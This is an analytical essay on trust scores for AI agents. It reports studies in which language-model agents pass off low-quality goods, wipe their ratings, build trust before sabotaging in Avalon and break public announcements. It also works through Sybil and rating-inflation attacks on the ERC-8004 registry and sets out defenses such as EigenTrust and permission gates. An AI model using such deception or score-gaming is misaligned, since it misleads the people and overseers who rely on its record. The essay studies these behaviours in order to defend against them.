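Of the ways to game a trust score, optimising the signal is the hardest to tell apart from good work. AgentMesh scores work by whether the recipient accepts it, so an agent can gain points just by making faults in its work harder to notice. The agent's record may then mislead readers about the quality of its work even though every entry is accurate.

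### Sellers that could cheat

Language-model agents use some of these strategies even when nobody tells them to. Lei and colleagues built a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. Sellers can advertise either kind as the other, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying. A seller earns $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality, compared with $4 for selling a high-quality one honestly. Buyers give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sellers can wipe their ratings and re-enter the market.

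In each of the ten rounds, the researchers also interviewed the sellers outside the game, asking five questions with two possible answers each. The sellers kept no memory of the interviews. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative answer in a market where ratings were the only protection for buyers.

| Strategy | Question, in short | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | If this were the last round, would you sell low quality? | 100% |
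| Re-entry (whitewashing) | Would you wipe a record full of bad reviews? | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Would you sell low quality while buyers know nothing about you? | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Would you cut prices to build a reputation quickly? | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Would you be dishonest until the ratings appear? | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues interpret the first result as showing that every seller plans to exploit the end of the market. The question doesn't quite support that, because it is hypothetical and selling low quality is honest if the seller advertises it as such, although the other answer, to "remain honest", implied that it was dishonest. The re-entry question told every seller that it had committed fraud and collected many bad reviews, whether or not this was true. The question about price cuts described something sellers couldn't do, because the platform fixed all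 prices. Differences between the percentages may therefore come partly from the wording.

The sellers' behavior in the market is better evidence. They wiped their ratings 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, and 26% of the units they listed were low-quality items advertised as high-quality. In the runs the researchers used to compare market rules, the share was about 13%.

Profit-seeking doesn't easily explain these figures. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's rating, so wiping a rating earned nothing. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every item. GPT-4o seems to have relied more on familiar ideas about how sellers behave than on calculating its earnings. Its instructions encouraged those ideas by making profit its sole objective, allowing it to advertise any quality regardless of the product, and listing re-entry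 among the available actions.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale if p exceeds one quarter. Sales of falsely advertised items fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers ended up better off. The penalty can't fully explain the drop either, because a seller could skip the deposit, cheat as before and still sell everything. The offer of a deposit may have changed how the model approached the task.

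### Loyal until it matters

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied agents that build trust before they exploit it. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played 188 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game with hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. Only the evil players and one good player, called Merlin, know who is on which side. The group chooses teams for up to five missions, and an evil player on a team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side wins if three missions succeed, unless the evil side then identifies Merlin.

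An evil player can sabotage missions from the start or help early ones succeed to gain the group's trust. Ellawela varied the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it generates before answering. Evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games (75%) at medium and high effort, compared with 27 of 76 games (36%) at low effort.

The 36% comes mostly or entirely from games played for other parts of the study. In Ellawela's direct comparison, which used six games at each effort level, the strategy appeared in no games at low effort, five at medium and four at high. The data support a difference between low effort and the other two levels, but not a steady rise. Agents also remembered earlier games, so the six games at each level were not independent tests.

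The prompts in Ellawela's study told evil players to sabotage missions, deceive the others and appear trustworthy. The study shows that a model with those instructions can come up with the tactic of behaving well early on without being given it. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would deceive anyone without such instructions.

The trusting side relied on players' reputations from earlier games, a mistake that a controller could make too. Ellawela assigned the roles at random in each game, so a player's past loyalty didn't predict which side it was on. Yet the two players described favourably most often in the first 20 games got 46% more places on teams over the next 30 than the two described favourably least often. Some agents noticed the problem, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

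### Plans and promises

The deceivers in Avalon had to hide their plans from other players, but researchers can ask agents for their plans. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of various games from economics. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action and announcement. It then made a non-binding public announcement, saw the others' announcements, and acted. The table shows the games in which groups running on a single model broke the fewest and the most announcements.

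| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort in the group set everyone's reward | 96.7%, when diners split a restaurant bill |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when fishers shared a lake that could collapse | 98.6%, when a bar was fun only if less than half the group went |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the lowest effort in the group set everyone's reward | 61.9%, when one volunteer had to pay or everyone lost |

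An agent's record of honesty in one setting may be a poor guide to its honesty in another, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit its record. A record can also go out of date within minutes. When Claude agents split a restaurant bill, they acted against all of their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second.

Where agents broke the most announcements, they had already stated over 90% of the deviations in their private plans. But when GPT-5.2 agents needed a volunteer, only 4.5% of their broken announcements matched a planned deception. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also text the model produces and may not reflect how it reaches its decisions. Asking separately for an action and an announcement may also suggest to the model that the two could differ.

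In the restaurant game, a trust score that counted broken announcements would rate both GPT-5.2 and Llama agents very low, even though Llama's agents did what was best for the group. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which left each of them with a payoff of 2. Llama agents did the reverse, and each received almost 3.

In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as non-binding. This led to differences in payoff that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent can therefore earn less by trusting a partner that never intended to cheat it.

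### From games to deployed agents

These studies show that models can find several of the strategies without step-by-step instructions, but not how often a deployed agent would use them. An interview records a model's answers about an imagined situation, while a game gives the model a goal, rules and often a good reason to deceive. The company's release agent hasn't been given a reason to release bad software, and it may have no indication that it has a trust score.

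The risk could also be higher outside a game. When an agent sells services on an open market, its owner profits from a good score and can manipulate the score directly or instruct the agent to do it. The Avalon results suggest that models given more time to reason will find such strategies more often, though this evidence comes from very few games.

None of the three studies used a computed score to control what agents could do. In the market study, ratings didn't affect sales, and in the other two, agents formed their own opinions of one another. The experiments therefore test whether models exploit trust, but not whether they learn to exploit a scoring formula.

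### A public register of ratings

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agents that have not dealt with each other before. It has been in use on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

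The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. An owner can sell the token, and the ratings go with it, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. The reputation registry stores ratings, each made up of a number and up to two free-text tags that describe what the number measures. Anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, wasn't yet running on any of the three main networks.

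| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of any dealings | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
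| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be a trustworthy score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the average to any value. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify. Manipulating the score must cost more than it can bring in. They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

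The first condition fails by design, because the standard lets reviewers record anything from a quality rating to revenue in dollars. Some reviewers use 1 to mean that an agent is reachable, while others give marks out of 100. If an agent has nine quality ratings of 90 and someone correctly records a 1 to show that it is reachable, its average drops to 81.1. Filtering by tag helps only if everyone uses the tag the same way, and reviewers on Ethereum use the "review" tag for both marks out of 5 and marks out of 100.

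Ratings can link to proof of payment or to a completed task to show that a real interaction took place, but hardly any do. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a payment system for agents. The other 93.8% may have paid in another way or used a free service, but nothing in the registry shows that they dealt with an agent.

The fourth condition compares the cost of an attack with what is at stake. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. Both sums are tiny, though, and past income isn't the same as what an attacker would gain. The researchers didn't measure whether a changed score led anyone to hire a different agent.

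### What one rating can do to an average

The registry has no official score. Its summary function returns the arithmetic mean of the ratings a user selects, and the mean is easy to manipulate when reviewers can enter almost any number.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, which add up to n × m. One further rating x makes the new mean (n × m + x)/(n + 1). To reach a target t, the rating has to be

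x = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If ten ratings average 80 and the target is 90, the formula gives 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. A single rating of 190 would reach the target, and the contract accepts it because the contract's limit is a number with 38 zeros. By the same formula, one rating of −800 would lower the agent's mean to 0. Additional honest ratings offer little protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

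An obvious improvement is to cap ratings at 100. The number of top ratings needed is then

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

rounded up to a whole number. In the example, k = 10 × 10/10 = 10, because ten ratings averaging 80 and ten of 100 have a mean of 90. On Base, ten ratings would cost under three cents. Most agents have far fewer honest ratings to outweigh. Looking only at tags that seem to use a scale from 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each chain needs just one more top rating to reach 90.

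One recommended defense is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. A median keeps a single absurd rating from skewing the score. The next table shows what happens when someone adds ratings of 100 to ten honest ratings of 80.

| Ratings of 100 added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8 | 80 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 80 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 90 |
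| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |

If a trust score is the median of an agent's ratings, an attacker can't control it with a minority of the ratings but can set it with a majority. With eleven false ratings, the attacker gets a better result from the median than from the mean. Rated agents have an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so an attacker usually needs only a few false ratings to form a majority. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit on ratings per reviewer would prevent this, but someone with many wallets could get around the limit by rating from each of them.

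### Does shared funding prove coordination?

A new wallet needs a small amount of the chain's currency before it can submit a rating, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. The shares of Sybil reviewers in the table of the three chains are based on these flags.

Shared funding is a reasonable clue but doesn't prove common control. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may use one wallet to send coins to thousands of unrelated customers. The method excludes smart contracts as sources of funds, but the paper doesn't mention excluding exchange wallets. Unrelated users would also share a funding source if a company paid their first fees. The method can also miss attackers who fund their wallets from separate sources. The true share of Sybils could therefore be higher or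 lower than reported.

Some groups behave in ways that make coordination much more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of those ratings were a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. These are very unlikely to be 80 independent customers. The flag may have missed this group because it excludes contracts as funders.

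Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily fraudulent. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers raised agents' scores by a median of 11 points, among agents that other reviewers had also rated. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Flagged reviewers on Base also rated nearly all of the 11,800 rated agents that had no description file, and it's hard to see who would gain from promoting those. An automated service that rates every registered agent would leave a similar pattern. For anyone calculating a score, motive matters less than the number of separate sources, because ratings from one operator's 80 wallets represent only one opinion.

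### Choosing which reviewers to count

The standard's designers can fairly answer much of this criticism, because they never presented the raw average as a trust score. The specification warns that an unfiltered summary is open to Sybil attacks, and the summary function requires users to list the reviewers they want to count. If a company counts only ratings from five partners it knows, thousands of ratings from strangers don't affect its results.

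But the standard is meant for agents that don't know each other, and its users may not know any of the reviewers either. They would then have to decide which reviewers to trust, which is as hard as deciding which agents to trust. With TRAVOS, an agent judges its sources by comparing their earlier reports with its own experience, but a newcomer has none. The specification leaves it to separate services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't yet exist, although a few projects compute their own scores. One of these, Helixa, scores agents on Base from 0 to 100 without using the raw average, but this helps only those who use Helixa.

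The researchers reported their findings to the Ethereum team and proposed changes for the standard's next revision. One change would limit the influence of each funding source instead of each wallet. This would have greatly reduced the weight of the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, but it would also treat unrelated customers of the same exchange as one person.

Another proposal is to require evidence of a real interaction. The registry doesn't currently check the proof of payment a reviewer supplies. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Checking the payments would help, but an owner could still pay their own agent from another wallet and get the money back, minus fees.

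False ratings would be more expensive if reviewers had to put down a deposit and lost it when their rating was successfully disputed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the value that depends on it. These disputes are hard to decide, because a blockchain can confirm that a payment took place, but somebody else has to judge whether the work was good.

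## What can be proved about scores under attack

Capping ratings or taking a median stops some attacks on a trust score, but an attacker can look for others. A proof covers every strategy that fits its assumptions, including strategies nobody has thought of yet. Some of the best-known proofs about reputation show that whole families of scores can't resist fake identities.

### Copying the network

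Suppose the only evidence is what agents report about one another. These reports form a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it trusts and a number on each arrow for how much. A reputation function turns the network into scores. As Traupman explains, the function is symmetric if relabelling the agents doesn't change the result, so an agent's score depends only on its place in the network. The unfiltered average rating in the ERC-8004 registry is symmetric because it treats every reviewer alike.

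Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function, meaning one that ignores agents' names, is Sybil-proof. In the proof, an attacker copies the network by inventing one identity for every real agent and having the invented identities rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The two halves of the network then differ only in names, so the function must give the copy of the top agent the same score as the top agent. The attacker now owns an identity that ties for first place, although no real agent has vouched for it. A symmetric function can avoid this only by giving everyone the same score, which would make it useless.

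The attack can be smaller than a copy of the whole network, which someone might notice. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), lists a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one identity. Limiting each owner to two accounts would therefore not make a symmetric score Sybil-proof.

The theorem doesn't apply if the controller measures trust from a chosen starting point, such as itself. It then follows the arrows outward from agents it already knows. No arrow leads from the real network into the copy, so the copy receives no trust. The theorem also doesn't apply to a score that the invoicing company's controller computes from its own release log, because invented reviewers can't add releases to the log.

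One such measure is maximum flow, which treats each arrow as a pipe and computes the most trust that can flow from the starting point to an agent. Suppose the controller extends 10 units of trust to the release agent and 5 to the security reviewer, and the release agent extends 8 to the security reviewer. The release agent then scores 10 and the security reviewer scores 5 + 8 = 13. If the release agent creates a thousand identities, none of them can score above 10, because any trust that reaches them must pass through the 10-unit pipe from the controller to the release agent.

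The release agent can still move into first place by withdrawing its trust in the security reviewer, which drops the reviewer's score to 5. Loiseau lists another measure, PathRank, that resists this as well. It ranks agents by the shortest path from the starting point, with strong trust counting as a short distance. If the security reviewer's shortest path runs through the release agent, the reviewer already ranks lower, so cutting the path doesn't improve the release agent's rank. But PathRank ignores most of the evidence, since an agent with ten recommendations ranks no higher than one with only the best of the ten.

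Any measure of this kind also rules out a single public score. Two companies with different starting points can give the same agent different scores, and an agent with no connection to either company gets no trust from either.

### Why newcomers have to pay

An attacker needs only one identity at a time for whitewashing. Loiseau explains it with a game in which players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

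If everyone can see who has cheated and refuses to cooperate with them, a cheater earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 if δ is at least one half. But this deterrent only works if cheaters can't escape their records. A cheater that can return under a new name for free earns 2 in every round.

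An entry fee can prevent this. Cheating gains a player 1 now and costs it the fee f in the next round, so the fee has to satisfy

f ≥ 1/δ

With δ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 1.11. An honest player that expects to earn 10 in total will pay it, but one that needs a single deal worth 1 will stay away.

Friedman and Resnick proved in 2001 that some such burden is unavoidable when identities are easy to replace. Their model has a large population of players with limited lifetimes who meet at random, can change identity and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. They proved that no other stable arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Entry fees allow players to trust newcomers, but keep out those with little to gain from joining.

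New agents have to start with a low trust score. The company could avoid this by giving each owner a single identity that the owner can't replace, but then someone has to check who the owners are.

### EigenTrust with four agents

EigenTrust uses chosen starting points too, but produces one set of scores for everybody. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with every other agent from its good ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total. Every agent therefore has exactly one unit of trust to hand out, which stops a dishonest one from gaining influence through extravagant praise. The algorithm then repeats this step until the scores settle:

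new score of an agent = (1 − a) × (trust it receives, weighted by the givers' scores) + a × (its share of the pre-trusted group)

The designers pick the pre-trusted agents in advance. The parameter *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust returns to those agents in each round.

Suppose the company pre-trusts only its security reviewer and sets a to 0.2. The security reviewer gives 80% of its trust to the test reviewer and 20% to the release agent. The test reviewer gives all its trust to the security reviewer. The release agent and an accomplice that has never worked for anyone else give all their trust to each other. In round one, the test reviewer receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the release agent receives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 0.2 returns to the security reviewer.

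| Agent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviewer (pre-trusted) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Test reviewer | 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Release agent | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Accomplice | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With a = 0, trust would flow from the reviewers to the two partners and never return, so the partners would eventually hold all of it. With a = 0.2, they end up with 33%. In general, a group that trusts only its own members holds (1 − a)/a times the trust that outsiders give it. That factor is 4 when a = 0.2, however many accomplices join. Raising a to 0.5 cuts the partners' share to 12.5%, but the scores then depend more on whom the company chose to pre-trust.

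Fake identities can still raise an agent's score, though. If the release agent had no accomplice to rate, EigenTrust would pass its leftover trust to the pre-trusted agents, and the release agent's score would be 0.09. Inventing one accomplice doubles that score. The pre-trusted agents limit how much Sybils can gain together, but they don't make the algorithm Sybil-proof.

The algorithm always settles on one set of scores, but the evidence that it protects anyone comes from simulations. In one, Kamvar and colleagues added malicious peers to 63 good ones, three of them pre-trusted, until the malicious ones made up 70% of the network. When these acted independently, about 10% of downloads were fake or broken. Mistakes by good peers alone caused 5%. The result assumes that the scores are computed honestly and that no pre-trusted peer belongs to a conspiracy. In the decentralised version, peers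 compute one another's scores and settle differences by majority vote, and a conspiracy of more than 40% of the network could corrupt the computation.

Newcomers are at a disadvantage here as well, because they start with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues reserve a 10% chance of selection for peers with a score of zero, so that new ones can build a record, and accept that some malicious peers will benefit. The scores are also relative, because they always add up to 1. The test reviewer's 0.26 therefore doesn't mean it is right 26% of the time, and the company can't derive a gate's threshold from it.

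### Harm limited by what a reviewer has earned

Resnick and Sami's *The Influence Limiter* (2007) limits the harm dishonest raters can do but doesn't try to keep them out. The method was designed for recommender systems, but it can work for any forecast whose outcome becomes known later.

Suppose the reviewers revise, one after another, the controller's estimate of the probability that a release is safe. Each has a balance R, which starts very low, perhaps at 0.001. A reviewer's weight w is its balance, up to a maximum of 1:

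new forecast = (1 − w) × previous forecast + w × reviewer's forecast

Once the controller knows how the release turned out, it measures the squared error of both forecasts and updates the balance:

new R = R + w × (error of previous forecast − error of reviewer's forecast)

A reviewer's balance grows if the reviewer would have improved the forecast and shrinks if it would have made the forecast worse. Because squared error is convex, the error of a blended forecast is never larger than the blend of the two errors, so a reviewer loses at least as much from its balance as it adds to the forecast's error. The balance also can't drop below zero, because the weight is never larger than the balance and no error is larger than 1. A reviewer's net harm, which is the error it adds minus any error it removed earlier, therefore can't exceed its starting balance. A thousand fake reviewers with 0.001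 each can together do at most one unit of net harm, about as much as a single forecast that is completely wrong.

This protection means that good reviewers gain influence slowly. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 before every release and a new reviewer always knows the right answer. The reviewer's balance grows by 25% with each release, so it takes 31 releases to reach full influence. The guarantee also requires a limit on identities, since a million fake reviewers could together do a thousand units of harm. Finally, the guarantee depends on outcomes, and a blocked release never has one.

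The theorem is about forecast errors, not financial losses. A reviewer can earn credit by being right about typo corrections, then use it to approve a release that exposes every customer's invoices. The earned credit would cover the forecast error, but the company would still be much worse off.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a bound on users' losses in communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user, so the average loss per interaction shrinks as users interact more. The bound holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

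### Payments limited by the trust that honest agents extend

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that expresses trust directly in money. Every arrow of the trust network has a capacity, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough capacity for it. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the purchase. A good report releases the reserved capacity and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the amount paid, while a bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer doesn't report by a deadline, the system releases the capacity without adding any.

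Suppose honest agents extend two arrows of $10 each to a group of fraudsters. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group has to cross one of these arrows, and each dollar of capacity can support only one payment at a time. So at any moment, the payments still waiting for a report plus any others that could go through total at most $20. The fraudsters can't raise this limit by creating more identities or trusting each other more.

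In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk didn't change. Under two other policies, which used everyone's ratings, the amount at risk was 10,000 times as large with 10,000 identities as with one. Zhang and colleagues designed those two policies for comparison, so the tests show that the software follows the theorem, but not how much an existing market would lose.

The network starts from "TrustRoots", which have the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers and must be honest. A new seller can buy its first capacity from a TrustRoot for an equal, non-refundable fee, so $10 of trust costs $10. This is the entry fee from the whitewashing game, and it prevents sellers from profiting just by creating new identities.

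Zhang and colleagues point out that the limit applies to losses at any one moment, not over time. A seller can raise this limit by working honestly. After $1,000 of good sales, buyers may trust it with up to $1,000 more, which it can then steal. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the capacity and the seller can steal another $20. AgentValve pays sellers immediately, so a bad report limits future losses but doesn't return the stolen money.

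Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good purchases. Another theorem limits this damage to H − 1 times what the attackers have paid honest sellers, where H is the largest number of arrows allowed in a path. With H = 10, each dollar paid could destroy up to nine dollars of trust. The attackers may also get some of that dollar back, since the limit is based on total payments, without deducting refunds or the value of what they bought.

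The main drawback is that honest payments can fail. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. In 44 cases, the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. With at most ten arrows per path and eight paths per payment, 50 payments went through. On an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more connections, all 100 went through. If the system is adopted while few agents have dealt with each other, it will refuse many payments.

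### Five layers and the weakest one

Trust-Gated Capability Control, by Nipu and colleagues, limits permissions instead of payments. It keeps five trust values for each agent, all with the update rule that counts failures more heavily:

1. epistemic: whether the agent's claims are right and its confidence is justified
2. behavioural: whether it cooperates
3. role: whether it keeps to its assigned job
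4. social: whether it is accountable to others
5. institutional: whether it follows the rules of the organisation

A weakness in a lower layer reduces the value of the layers above it. If T is a layer's own trust, the system multiplies it by one factor for each lower layer k:

factor = 1 − C × (1 − T of layer k)

C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the higher layer depends on the lower one. If an agent's epistemic trust is 0.3 and its behavioural trust is 0.9, the behavioural layer's effective trust is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.585 when C = 0.5, and 0.27 when C = 1.

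The system then combines the five effective values into one composite score with a power mean:

composite = (sum of weight × effective trust^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p is negative, so small values dominate the composite. The table shows the composite for an agent with one layer at 0.3 and four at 0.9, with equal weights and no dependence between layers.

| Exponent p | Composite | Highest composite the theorem allows |
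|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average, for comparison) | 0.78 | Not covered |
| −2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| −6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Towards −∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent receives a permission only if its composite score reaches the threshold for that permission and each layer the permission requires reaches its own minimum. The system rechecks both conditions at every step and automatically withdraws the permission if either fails.

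The main theorem concerns an agent that seems perfectly cooperative while its trust in some lower layer has dropped to δ or less. It guarantees that the agent loses every permission whose threshold is above κδ, where

κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p)

With five equal weights and p = −2, κ is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. A layer at 0.3 therefore guarantees only a composite of at most 0.67, so the theorem does not rule out granting a permission with a threshold of 0.6. The guarantee is cautious, since the composite would be 0.58, below that threshold, even if the other four layers were perfect.

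The theorem's limit follows from the power mean alone, so it doesn't depend on the formula that passes weakness upward and would hold even with every C at zero. The rule's separate minimum for each required layer is stronger, because any minimum above 0.3 stops an agent that scores 0.3 in that layer. A company could get most of the protection from those minimums alone.

The guarantee can weaken when the weights change. The system gives more weight to layers that have recently caused failures, so an attacker's best target is a layer that hasn't. If that layer has a weight of 0.05 and p is −2, κ is 4.5 and the limit for a layer at 0.3 is 1.34, which no composite could exceed anyway. Nipu and colleagues cite a standard result that adaptive weights do almost as well as the best fixed ones, but it applies to weights based on the sum of all past losses. Their formula uses a moving average, so the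 result doesn't carry over directly.

The theorem also assumes that the damage shows up in the compromised layer's checks, so it doesn't cover an agent that passes those checks but causes harm elsewhere. Nipu and colleagues describe an attacker whose claims become unreliable while it remains agreeable, but a competent saboteur has no reason to make unreliable claims. The release agent could answer every test question correctly, with appropriate confidence, and still ship a version that exposes invoices.

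### A simulated traitor

Nipu and colleagues tested the system on one simulated agent in 400 runs. For the first 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of the checks in every layer. After that, it passed only 30% of epistemic checks but still passed 93% of behavioural ones. With p = −6 and a threshold of 0.55, the system withdrew the agent's permission an average of 3.1 steps after the change (median 2). A gate based only on behavioural checks would never have withdrawn it.

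This is faster than the theorem guarantees. With equal weights, the theorem guarantees revocation at that threshold once epistemic trust falls to 0.42, which takes about 22 steps under the paper's update rule. After two failed checks in a row, epistemic trust has dropped only from about 0.75 to 0.68. Unless another layer fell at the same time, that drop can push the composite below 0.55 only if the composite was already at about 0.61 or lower.

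An honest agent in the same position would also lose its permission after two failures in a row, which happens about once in 110 checks if the agent is 90% reliable. The paper doesn't report how often honest agents lost permissions, or the values of C needed to calculate it. The quick response may therefore come partly from a gate that is very strict with every agent.

The other reported checks provide little evidence about security. The composite stayed within its mathematical limits in all 20,000 random cases, as it must if the proof is right. No language model took part, and the attacker followed a fixed script. Nipu and colleagues claim to have broken the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, the finding that agents reveal more than necessary to partners they trust. But the simulation has only one agent, so it can't show whether other agents would reveal less to it.

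Even a perfect check produces evidence only after the agent has acted. Withdrawing permission after two or three steps limits the damage if each step is small and reversible. If the first bad step publishes every customer's invoices, withdrawing permission comes too late to prevent the damage. The company has to limit what a single action can do, as AgentValve does with a payment.

Suppose two agents have behaved identically so far, but one is honest and the other is waiting for a valuable opportunity to cheat. Any score computed from their conduct will be the same for both, however good the formula, so no theorem about the score can help tell them apart. A proof can still bound the harm the dishonest agent could do, and the company can use that bound without knowing which agent it has hired. The bound holds only if the proof's assumptions are true and the software actually computes the formula.

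## What it means to verify a score

People call a trust score "verified" after checking any one of four claims:

- The stated rule produces this number from the stated inputs.
- The score and its evidence come from the named source, and nobody has altered them.
- The evidence is true.
- The software that uses the score has the properties its designers promise.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose the invoicing company's release agent has made 20 releases and the company had to withdraw six. Its Beta score is 15/22, or 0.68, so a gate at 0.75 should stop it. If someone with access to the record changed four of the failures to successes, the score would rise to 0.86, and everyone who recomputed it from the altered record would get the same result.

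The company could have its deployment service sign every entry, which would expose the change. But if the service records a success whenever an installation finishes without an error, it may sign 20 successes even though six of them are wrong. The score would then be 0.95, computed correctly from authentic but inaccurate entries.

If the company corrects the evidence, the score returns to 0.68, but a fault in the controller could still let the next release through. AgentMesh's default score can similarly let an action through when a lookup fails.

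Even if all four claims hold, the score may be a poor predictor of what the agent does next, and only testing can show how well it predicts. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif makes a related criticism of agent systems in general, that current designs mix identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust, and proposes a separate layer for each.

### Recomputing the number

HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* describes a draft method for scoring agents, models and tools that lets anyone repeat the calculation. HOL, short for Hashgraph Online, publishes the inputs and weights. Small programs called adapters convert each raw signal, such as uptime or a test result, into a component from 0 to 100. The score is the weighted average of the components. Each record also carries a timestamp and the version of the configuration that produced it, which is 3 in HOL's sample:

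| Component | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.7 | 1 |
| Credibility on Ethos, an outside rating service | 73.1 | 1 |
| Output checks: quality | 92.3 | 1 |
| Output checks: coverage | 85 | 1 |
| Arithmetic test | 86 | 0.5 |

The weighted values add up to 393.1 and the weights to 4.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 87.36, which rounds to the 87.4 in HOL's sample, so the final step is right. Most of the earlier steps are also easy to follow. For example, an uptime of 0.997 becomes 99.7, and an arithmetic result of 0.86 becomes 86. But the sample lists only one signal for the output checks, 0.94, and doesn't show how it becomes 92.3 and 85, the values of two components that together carry 44% of the weight.

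Recomputing a score doesn't show that its weights make sense. By default, HCS-25 gives a weight of 6 to results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A tier based on the model's parameter count gets a weight of 2, and uptime gets 1. If the sample agent also had an arena component, that component would count for more than all the others combined. An arena component of 50 would lower the agent's score to 66.0, and one of 95 would raise it to 91.7.

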